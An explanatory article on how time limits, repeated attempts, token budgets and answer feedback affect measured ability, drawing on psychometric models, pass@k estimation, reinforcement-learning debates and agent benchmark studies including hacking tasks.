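Computerised tests record how long each answer takes, which gives psychometricians a way to separate speed from ability. Van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, proposed a model that gives each person an ability θ and a speed τ. Leaving out a term for lucky guesses, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

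P(correct) = Φ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test takers, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The time *T* the person takes has its own equation:

ln *T* = β − τ + ε, with ε normally distributed with standard deviation 1/α.

Here β measures how much work the question takes, and α measures how consistent the times are. The model treats speed as the amount of work divided by the time spent on it, as van der Linden explains in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (2009). At a second level, the model describes how θ and τ vary together in the population. Their correlation is estimated from the data and may be positive, negative or zero.

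Suppose Anna has ability 1 and speed −0.4, while Ben has ability 0 and speed 0.4. They face questions with *a* = 1, *b* = 0, α = 2 and a β that gives someone of speed zero a typical time of 60 seconds. Anna typically takes 60 × e^0.4, or about 90 seconds, and gets 84% right. Ben typically takes 40 seconds and gets 50% right. With a one-minute limit per question, Anna finishes in time only Φ(−0.8), or 21%, of the time. The model treats accuracy and time as independent once ability and speed are fixed, so her chance of answering correctly within the limit is 0.21 × 0.84, or about 18%.

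| Limit per question | Anna's chance of scoring | Ben's chance of scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One minute | 18% | 39% |
| Three minutes | 77% | 50% |
| No limit | 84% | 50% |

Ben looks twice as good as Anna under the one-minute limit and much worse under the three-minute limit, though neither has changed. To estimate Anna's ability and speed separately, a tester could give her twenty such questions without a limit. If she gets 17 right, her estimated ability is the value of θ for which Φ(θ) = 0.85, about 1.04. If the average logarithm of her times is 4.50, her estimated speed is ln 60 − 4.50, or about −0.41. If the test has a limit, the tester knows only that each unfinished answer would have taken longer than the limit. Statisticians have methods for such cut-off times, and evaluators can use them for AI runs too.

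The model assumes that each person keeps a steady pace through the test, and θ is the ability shown at that pace, not what the person could do with unlimited time. If Anna slowed down, she might do better than 84%, but a single test can't show by how much. Later researchers have relaxed the assumption of a steady pace. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (Mutak, 2024) describes one extension that lets speed change during the test, and others that account for guessing and for test takers who stop trying.

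### Does extra time help everyone?

Many exam boards give extra time to test takers with disabilities, often 50% more. If a student reads slowly because of dyslexia, a history exam with a strict time limit partly measures reading speed. Supporters usually argue that extra time removes this disadvantage without giving an unfair benefit. That argument holds only if extra time helps students with the disability and does little for anyone else, which researchers call the interaction hypothesis.

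The evidence doesn't support the hypothesis in that strong form. Zuriff's *Extra Examination Time for Students With Learning Disabilities* (2000) reviewed five studies and found at best weak support for the idea that only students with learning disabilities benefit. *Test Accommodations for Students With Disabilities* (2005), by Sireci, Scarpati and Li, reviewed a larger set of studies and found that extra time generally helped students with and without disabilities, but helped those with disabilities more. Even that pattern doesn't always appear. On a timed arithmetic test given by Lewandowski and colleagues (2007), children without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder gained more from extra time than those with it.

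The arithmetic result is less surprising if the test was close to a pure speed test. When questions are easy and plentiful, the fastest people gain the most from each extra minute. On a harder test with a tight limit, the people who gain most may be those who were working correctly but hadn't finished. The benefit of extra time therefore depends on the test as well as the person, and a gain for everyone suggests that the standard limit was too tight for everyone.

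Comparing AI models raises a similar problem. If an evaluator gives a larger budget only to a model that writes unusually long reasoning, a higher score doesn't show that the original cap was unfair to that model in particular. The other models might have gained as much or more, and the evaluator has to give them the larger budget too to find out.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

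Psychometricians have to infer much of the speed–accuracy trade-off from differences between people and from statistical assumptions, because a person who retakes an exam remembers the questions and may be tired. An evaluator can measure a model's trade-off directly by running the same tasks at several budgets, since every run can start from the same weights with no memory of earlier attempts. The evaluator can also run a hundred copies at once.

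Anna's pace is fairly stable, but a model's speed in seconds depends on how fast the provider serves it. The number of tokens a model needs is a better counterpart to τ, though that too changes if a developer lets users choose how much the model reasons. This matters for any trial that times human experts against AI agents, because the amount of work done in an hour is much less definite for a model than for a person.

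The second level of van der Linden's model is harder still to apply to AI. It treats test takers as a sample from a population, so that data on thousands of people help to estimate the ability of one. A few companies make most of the leading AI models, often by building on their own earlier ones, and a dozen such models are a poor basis for that kind of estimate. The demands of each question may also differ between people and AI models. A puzzle that takes most people ten minutes may take a model a few hundred tokens, while a long, routine task that people find easy may use up the model's whole budget.

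## Experiments that vary the number of attempts

The simplest way to vary a model's budget is to let it try the same task more times. With a success rate of *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success, pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, grows quickly:

| Chance of success per attempt | 16 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 15% | 63% | over 99.9% |
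| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An evaluator who tries a task once will almost certainly see a model with a 1% success rate fail. An evaluator who tries it a hundred times will probably see at least one success. (The formula covers separate attempts only. An agent that submits several answers within one long run can learn from each rejection, so its chances may change as it goes.)

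### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

Nobody knows *p* in advance, so evaluators have to estimate it. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. The evaluator draws *n* samples, where *n* is at least *k*, counts the *c* samples that succeed, and calculates

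pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain only failures. Suppose two of 200 samples succeed and we want pass@100. A random group of 100 misses both successes with probability 100/200 × 99/199, or about 25%, so the estimate is 75%.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate straight into the first formula gives a biased estimate. Here the observed rate is 1%, so this shortcut gives 63%. If the true success rate is 1%, the true pass@100 is also 63%, but over many sets of 200 samples the shortcut would give about 55% on average. The better estimator would give 63% on average, although it can be well off in any single set.

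Neither method helps much when every sample fails, because both estimate pass@k as zero. Yet 200 failures in a row are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, a model given 100 attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time.

The best sampling settings also depend on the number of attempts. Temperature controls how often the software picks a token the model rates as less likely. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for a hundred, because a hundred nearly identical attempts are little better than one. An evaluator who tunes the settings for one attempt and then extrapolates will therefore underestimate what the model could do in a hundred.

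### When success is only chance

A program that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options has a 25% chance of being right on each attempt and a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. One success in many attempts is therefore weak evidence of ability whenever guessing could have produced it.

This problem also affects questions without listed options. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a model on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. The model scored 100% with 8,192 attempts per problem. Random guessing among those 30 answers would find the right one within 100 attempts about 97% of the time.

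Guessing is much less of a problem when the answer is a long program that must pass a set of tests or a proof that a computer checks line by line. For tasks with short answers, an evaluator can calculate how often blind guessing would succeed for each number of attempts *k* and give the model credit only for doing better.

### Up to ten thousand attempts per problem

The best-known experiment on repeated attempts is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). It used two sets of mathematics word problems, a set of formal proofs, a set of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite, in which a model has to fix real software bugs. It drew 10,000 independent samples per problem on the first four, and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each sample was a full agent run.

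The share of problems solved at least once, called coverage, rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming problems. Current models score much higher, but the experiment showed that a single attempt can make a model seem unable to solve problems that it solves when given more attempts.

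More attempts didn't always help. Models from the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. That is much stronger evidence of inability than one failure, since it limits the success rate on each problem to about 0.03%. But a long run of failures may also be due to a faulty test. In the easier set of word problems, the larger Llama 3 model was marked wrong on all 10,000 attempts at only one problem, and that problem's answer key was wrong.

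In many cases, coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 100 attempts to 1,000 added about as much as going from 10 to 100. This seems to conflict with the formula, in which the chance of failing a given problem shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the mix of problems. Suppose the success rates in a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is then 1/(*k* + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and still 1% after 99. For a single problem with a 50% success rate, the failure rate is already 0.2% after nine attempts.

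Easy problems are solved early, so the later gains come from problems with very low success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large *k*, the negative logarithm of average pass@k falls in proportion to *k*^(−*b*) if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). They also prove the converse under mild conditions. A smaller *b* means that more problems have success rates near zero and that the average improves more slowly. A slow rise in the average therefore doesn't mean that pass@k rises slowly on every problem. An evaluator can also fit a distribution to the success rates from a modest number of attempts and use it to forecast average pass@k for larger numbers. On artificial data, this method estimated *b* with about a tenth of the error of the usual method.

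### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

High coverage is useful only to someone who can find the correct answer among the samples, and even automatic checks are imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that didn't always produce the same result for the same solution.

The word problems had no automatic checker, so the researchers tried selecting the most common answer, the answer that a second model scored highest, and a combination of the two. All three methods stopped improving somewhere between one hundred and several hundred samples. Choosing the most common answer fails, for example, when the correct one appears only once in a thousand samples. On the harder set, coverage for the smaller Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000, while the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

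With 10,000 attempts, the model solves 98% of the problems for a user who can recognise a correct answer and 41% for one who can't. Pass@k gives the first figure, even when the model's users can't check its answers.

Brown and colleagues suggested translating informal mathematics into Lean, a formal proof language, so that computers could check solutions to more problems. This has since become common. In November 2026, the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers in a large OpenAI release came with Lean code.

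### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or only make them reliable?

Developers commonly improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They have the model attempt many problems, check the answers automatically, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. This training clearly raises the score on a single attempt. But in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that as the number of attempts increased, the base models (the models before this training) caught up with the trained ones and then overtook them.

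The crossover usually came at tens or hundreds of attempts, and it appeared in mathematics, programming and visual problems. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, with 128 attempts each, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find solutions more efficiently but teaches it no fundamentally new ways of reasoning and shrinks the range of problems it can solve.

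To check whether the base models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school-level problems, the base model solved 25 in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of these at least one sample contained valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the same was true for five of the six problems they could judge. The programming results are also difficult to explain by luck.

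Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made the same check on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. A smaller model judged each piece of reasoning several times. By this measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. The result depends on a judge that sometimes contradicted itself, but the trained model kept its lead on AIME even when reasoning counted as correct only if every judgement was favourable. Guessing therefore seems to explain part of the crossover, mainly on hard problems with short answers.

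According to Wen and colleagues, Mingjie Liu and others argued that earlier experiments had stopped training too early for real exploration to begin. They reported new patterns of reasoning in their own model, but also a loss at large *k*. Extending ordinary training doesn't seem to be enough. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) extended it from 5 passes through the training problems to 20. On two difficult benchmarks, the average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

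The likely cause is that training typically uses only about eight attempts per problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calculates that if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of cases. The model then learns almost nothing from that problem. Training on easier problems also makes the model's attempts more alike, so the rare correct solution may disappear. In Zhou's experiments, the losses were mainly on problems that the base model rarely solved but could solve with enough attempts.

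A decline at large *k* can therefore occur even if the model also learns to solve new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems with no success in 256 attempts became solvable during training, although more went from solved to unsolved. The newly solved problems are limited evidence of learning, because a problem with a 0.3% success rate has a 46% chance of producing no success in 256 attempts and a 54% chance of producing at least one in the next 256, even without training. They found stronger evidence when they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

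Wang and colleagues trained models on single steps in invented systems of algebra and tested them on problems of two to five steps. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average success rate on these improved problems was about 60%. This jump is too large to be noise. The problems were artificial, but the result shows that this kind of training can do more than make existing successes a little more frequent.

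Part of the dispute disappears once each side states the number of attempts. With one attempt per problem, the trained model can solve problems that the base model can't, but with 256 attempts, the base model can solve some that the trained model can't.

### Who sets the minimum probability?

A model with almost any nonzero success rate on a task will succeed given enough attempts, so several researchers have proposed counting a task as within a model's ability only if the model succeeds on more than some minimum share of attempts. Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a minimum of 12.5% and counted a rate below about 2.3% as inability.

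Dragoi and colleagues had earlier suggested reporting the result for every possible minimum. Their Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. On five types of mathematics problem, a base model solved 14.9% of the problems at least 20% of the time, but only 1.1% at least 80% of the time. After a common form of reinforcement learning, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ:

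pass@k = ∫₀¹ *k*(1 − τ)^(*k* − 1) Cover@τ dτ.

All values of τ count equally at *k* = 1, but at *k* = 1,000 more than 99% of the weight falls on values below 0.5%, so the score barely reflects whether the model solves any problem reliably.

The two minimum success probabilities that Wang and colleagues use follow from drawing 8 and 128 samples, so each depends on a chosen number of attempts. The model in their five-step example succeeds 0.24% of the time. It has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts and counts as unable. With 1,024 attempts and a checker, the same model would succeed about 92% of the time.

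A minimum success rate doesn't reliably exclude lucky guesses either. Someone guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, twice the rate that Wang and colleagues require. A model that finds a valid proof of a hard theorem once in a hundred attempts falls below even their lower threshold, though nobody could have guessed the proof. To tell luck from ability, an evaluator has to compare the success rate with the rate expected from blind guessing on that task.

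The right minimum success rate, like the right budget, depends on who will rely on the claim. A company whose customers see one answer each may need 99%, while a mathematician with a proof checker and money for a thousand attempts can work with 0.1%. An evaluator who doesn't know who will use the result can publish the whole Cover@τ curve, or the number of successes on each task, and let readers apply their own minimum.

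### Four thousand problems, mostly tried once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by a model it had not released. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was prompted once for most of the problems. If each group counts as one problem that the model solved or made some progress on, it succeeded on about 9% of them.

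The number of failures is rarely known. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems that summer, at less than $2,000 each, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

The roughly 3,600 remaining failures show that the model doesn't usually solve problems like these in one attempt, but they show very little about any particular problem, because a problem that the model solves half the time still has a 50% chance of being among them.

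They also don't show how many of the problems the model would solve with more attempts. At one extreme, every problem might have the same 9% success rate, and ten more independent attempts at each would solve about 62% of the remaining ones. At the other extreme, the model might be certain to solve 372 problems and have no chance on the rest, so more attempts would solve no more problems. One attempt per problem produces the same total in both cases. A second attempt at all 4,000 would distinguish them, because the model would solve only about 35 problems both times in the first case and all 372 in the second. The truth is probably in between, since success rates on other sets of problems vary widely.

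The failed problems might also need longer attempts, not more attempts of the same length. Most of the published results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That figure covers only the successes, and the failures may have used more or less. If a proof takes thirty hours to find, ten separate three-hour attempts may all fail. Some of the problems may also have no proof that anyone could feasibly find. Outside researchers can't test these possibilities by rerunning the failed problems, because the papers came from a model that OpenAI has not released, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI maths release*.

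## Experiments that vary the token budget of agents

An evaluator can test whether a task needs a longer attempt by raising the cap on each run and leaving the model, task and scaffold unchanged. Repeating attempts of the same length can't show this. AISI and the security company Irregular raised the cap on hacking tasks in a study published in March 2026, each using part of its own private task set. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, twenty times its usual cap, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used context compaction or something similar.

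For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 10 million tokens to 20 million therefore raises the success rate about as much as going from one million to two million, but takes ten times as many additional tokens. This is probably because tasks differ enormously in how many tokens they need, so each doubling brings more of them within the budget.

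Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets than models released that month. According to AISI, many earlier models had trouble tracking their progress, recovering from failures and planning far ahead, so larger budgets mostly increased the expense. This supports the earlier point that using a long run well is a skill. An older model that fails at 2.5 million tokens may well fail at 50 million too. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar limit across several benchmarks, where for a given amount of training compute, extra tokens stop helping beyond some point.

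AISI cautions that it made too few runs to measure success rates precisely. The study covered only hacking, and AISI couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the models.

### Seven benchmarks under one set of rules

McFadyen and colleagues extended the test to other fields. Their main experiment used three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, while SWE-Bench Pro tasks require changes to real software projects. FrontierMath contains advanced mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many subjects. In HealthBench, the model answers medical queries and a second model scores the answers against criteria written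 by doctors. The researchers also reanalysed AISI's results on two hacking benchmarks, which came from a different but overlapping set of models.

In the main experiment, every model used the same simple scaffold, which included compaction and allowed many submissions. Each model did ten runs of each task. In five of them, the software reported after every submission whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned). In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer was saved. The token caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million.

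A single long run is enough to estimate the result at every smaller budget. If an agent first submits a correct answer after 3 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at budgets below 3 million and a success at budgets of 3 million or more. Averaging over all runs at each budget gives the capability curve. This works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller cap. An agent told that it had few tokens left might have submitted something sooner. The method also can't show that a longer run did harm, because it counts a correct answer as a success even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one.

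The next table compares each benchmark's score at the largest budget that published evaluations typically allow with its score at the cap McFadyen and colleagues used. The ± figures show the spread of the gains. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Largest typical budget (tokens) | Tested cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
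| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two largest gains are hard to interpret. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving 1.4 more problems, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. The spread is almost as large as the gain, which suggests that some models benefited a lot and others hardly at all. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

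On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools and could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply. A model could therefore use millions of tokens only by replying many times, and it mostly submitted one short answer after another. The 11.9-point gain comes largely from extra attempts rather than from longer thought about one answer.

TerminalBench's small gain is misleading for a different reason. Its token cap rose by only about a third, from 7.3 million to 10 million. At the rate scores rose, a tenfold increase would add roughly nine points, nearly as much as on FrontierMath, though this estimate extrapolates from a short piece of the curve. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro scores, by contrast, were almost flat, rising only 0.3 points when the budget nearly doubled.

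### Why AISI reports a gain of 25%

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software-engineering tasks by about 25%, and it names the same two benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points because they started from the top of the published range, which is 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement happens below those budgets.

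AISI doesn't specify whether it means 25 percentage points or a relative increase of 25%. The average score on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens was about 66%, so the score at one million would have been about 41% on the first reading and 53% on the second. Either increase is much larger than 1.3 points.

For TerminalBench, the lower starting point is also closer to normal practice. Each task has its own time limit, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the 7.3 million tokens from the longest limit, while the 10-minute limit corresponds to about 930,000. The time limit on a typical task therefore stops an agent while more tokens would still raise scores steeply, so a failure there is weaker evidence of inability than the gain of 1.3 points suggests.

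### Which runs actually ran out of tokens

Even when performance is still rising with the token budget, the cap may not have caused most of the remaining failures. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how each run ended. The runs with feedback are the most informative, because an agent that repeats an answer in those runs has already been told that it is wrong.

| Benchmark | Runs that succeeded | Runs that ended in repeated answers | Runs that used up their tokens | Share of failures that used up their tokens |
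| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 39% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 1% |

At these caps, only TerminalBench had many failures in which the agent was still working when its tokens ran out. On the other three benchmarks, most failed agents had budget left but kept submitting essentially the same answer. Repeating an answer with budget left is better evidence of inability than hitting a cap, at least for this scaffold. It isn't conclusive, because the software stopped these runs after as few as three equivalent submissions in a row. The agent might have changed its approach on a later submission or in a fresh run.

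### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can get a higher score than an older one because it solves tasks the older one never solved, because it succeeds more often on the same tasks, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes within the cap more often. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs.
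- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

They then used regressions to estimate how each one changed with a model's release date. The estimated differences between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty are below. "Unclear" means the estimate was not statistically significant.

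| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | Unclear |
| AISI's separate hacking tasks | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | Unclear |
| HealthBench | +10 | Unclear | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks, and on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking tasks the increase was significantly larger for harder tasks. Efficiency improved less consistently, on four of the six benchmarks. The comparison may understate gains in efficiency, since newer models also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens. But the same four benchmarks showed an improvement when the researchers could limit the comparison to tasks that every model had solved.

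Reach depends partly on reliability, because a task counts as reached only if the model succeeds in at least two of five runs. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has only an 8% chance of meeting this requirement, while one that solves it half the time has an 81% chance. An apparently new ability may therefore be an old one that has become more reliable. Requiring two successes excludes some lucky guesses, but it also hides abilities that the model shows only rarely.

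As models improve, a fixed token budget can become more adequate for some tasks and less adequate for others. If a new model needs a quarter of the tokens for tasks that older models could already do, a given cap becomes more generous for those tasks. But if it can also do harder tasks that take 30 million tokens, a test capped at 2.5 million will miss that new ability. On the hacking tasks, this second effect was strong enough that AISI's estimates of the length of tasks models can complete rose faster over time at the larger budget.

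The averages also hide regressions. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An older model's success on a task therefore doesn't guarantee that a newer model from the same company can do it.

### Is "wrong, try again" an opportunity or help?

Letting agents submit more than once improved results on all five main benchmarks. Submissions after the first raised the share of runs with at least one successful answer by between 6 percentage points (FrontierMath) and 17 percentage points (Humanity's Last Exam), averaged over runs with and without feedback.

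Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where later submissions added 25 points when agents learned that their answers were wrong and 9 points when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro the figures were 16 and 13 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

Telling an agent that its answer is wrong mainly gives it a reason to keep looking, since the message contains no part of the right answer. Without this feedback, an agent that believes its first answer tends to repeat it until the software ends the run. On the two benchmarks where feedback clearly helped, successful runs used slightly more submissions with feedback than without it. Feedback can therefore be seen as a form of opportunity, because it kept agents trying when they would otherwise have settled for a wrong answer.

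On the other hand, an expert who answers a hard question has to judge whether the answer is good enough, and an exam partly tests that judgement. An examiner who says "wrong, try again" makes some of that judgement for the candidate, who may also be able to guess the answer given enough tries. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because an agent with hundreds of submissions could try every option.

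As with any checker, whether feedback belongs in an evaluation depends on whether the agent's users would have the same signal. An attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so leaving feedback out of a hacking task would understate what the agent can do. Someone with an unanswered research question has no answer key, so feedback on such a task gives the agent help it wouldn't have in real use. McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend correctness feedback mainly for tasks that have an outside way to check the result. SWE-Bench Pro falls in between. Developers can run their own tests, but the agents in this experiment were told whether they had passed the benchmark's tests, which may catch mistakes that a developer's tests would miss.

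Success on Humanity's Last Exam with feedback therefore shows what a model can do with an answer key, and it would be wrong to report that success as something the model can achieve alone.

The runs without feedback also got some help from the scoring. McFadyen and colleagues counted such a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even though the agent didn't know which one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct answer stayed with it.

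These complications matter less for the effect of the budget itself. On FrontierMath, raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without, so the extra tokens helped whether or not the agent learned that it was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so nearly half of the gain with feedback depended on the answer key.

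### One run of ten million tokens or ten runs of one million

McFadyen and colleagues used the same runs to compare serial with parallel use of the budget. For each benchmark, they calculated how often one run would succeed with the total budget, and how often at least one of ten runs would succeed with a tenth of it each.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
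| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |

On questions that need no tools, a model can produce an answer in a few thousand tokens, so starting over soon becomes more useful than extending a run. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs do better than one run with the same total budget only when each of the ten has at least 2.3 million tokens. With less than that, too many runs end before the agent has made enough progress. An evaluator who split 10 million tokens into ten runs of 1 million each would get more failures there than one who used them all on a single run.

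The HealthBench figure is probably too high. For this comparison, the researchers counted a reply as successful if its score passed a fixed mark, and the model that scored the replies made sizeable errors in both directions. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on average, but a task counts as solved if any of ten runs passes the mark. An error in the agent's favour can therefore turn a failure into a success, while an error against it often makes no difference because another run has passed. They found no comparable problem on Humanity's Last Exam, where the judge wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

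Newer models generally gained less from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. This may be because newer models are better at noticing and correcting mistakes within a run, so they have less need to start again. The best way to divide a budget can therefore change between generations, and an evaluator who keeps splitting the budget because it worked for an older model may underestimate a newer one.

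### Tasks that take people days or weeks

The longest hacking task in these studies is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Folkerts and colleagues describe it in a paper from AISI and Irregular. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI reports that in later tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

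Even with a large enough budget, a few failures can mislead an evaluator about whether a model can do a task. If GPT-5.5 succeeds in 30% of runs, there is a 17% chance that five runs will include no successes.

Counting completed steps gives more information than recording only a pass or fail. McFadyen and colleagues studied five models with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Three were still completing more steps as the budget grew. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had both levelled off, but Sonnet 4.5 was completing few of the steps and Mythos Preview most of them. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model is stuck or that it has little left to gain, and only the height of the curve distinguishes the two. If an evaluator had recorded only complete attacks, the three models still making progress might have looked as stuck as Sonnet 4.5.

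MirrorCode, a software engineering benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, allows even larger token budgets. According to Epoch AI, each attempt in the paper that introduced the benchmark had up to one billion tokens, except on the largest programs, and no time limit. Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, partly because many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task even when the work would take a person weeks. Agents can run the original program, read the documentation and test their own version against a set of examples.

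Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. A $10 limit would have stopped the run at about 4% of its total cost.

According to the paper's overall results, quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), at least one run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, and for four more the best run passed over 99% of the tests. Agents had particular trouble with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. Because the budgets were so large, failures on such programs are better evidence of inability than failures under a $10 cap. However, an agent might still succeed with more attempts, a different scaffold or, on the largest programs, an even bigger budget.

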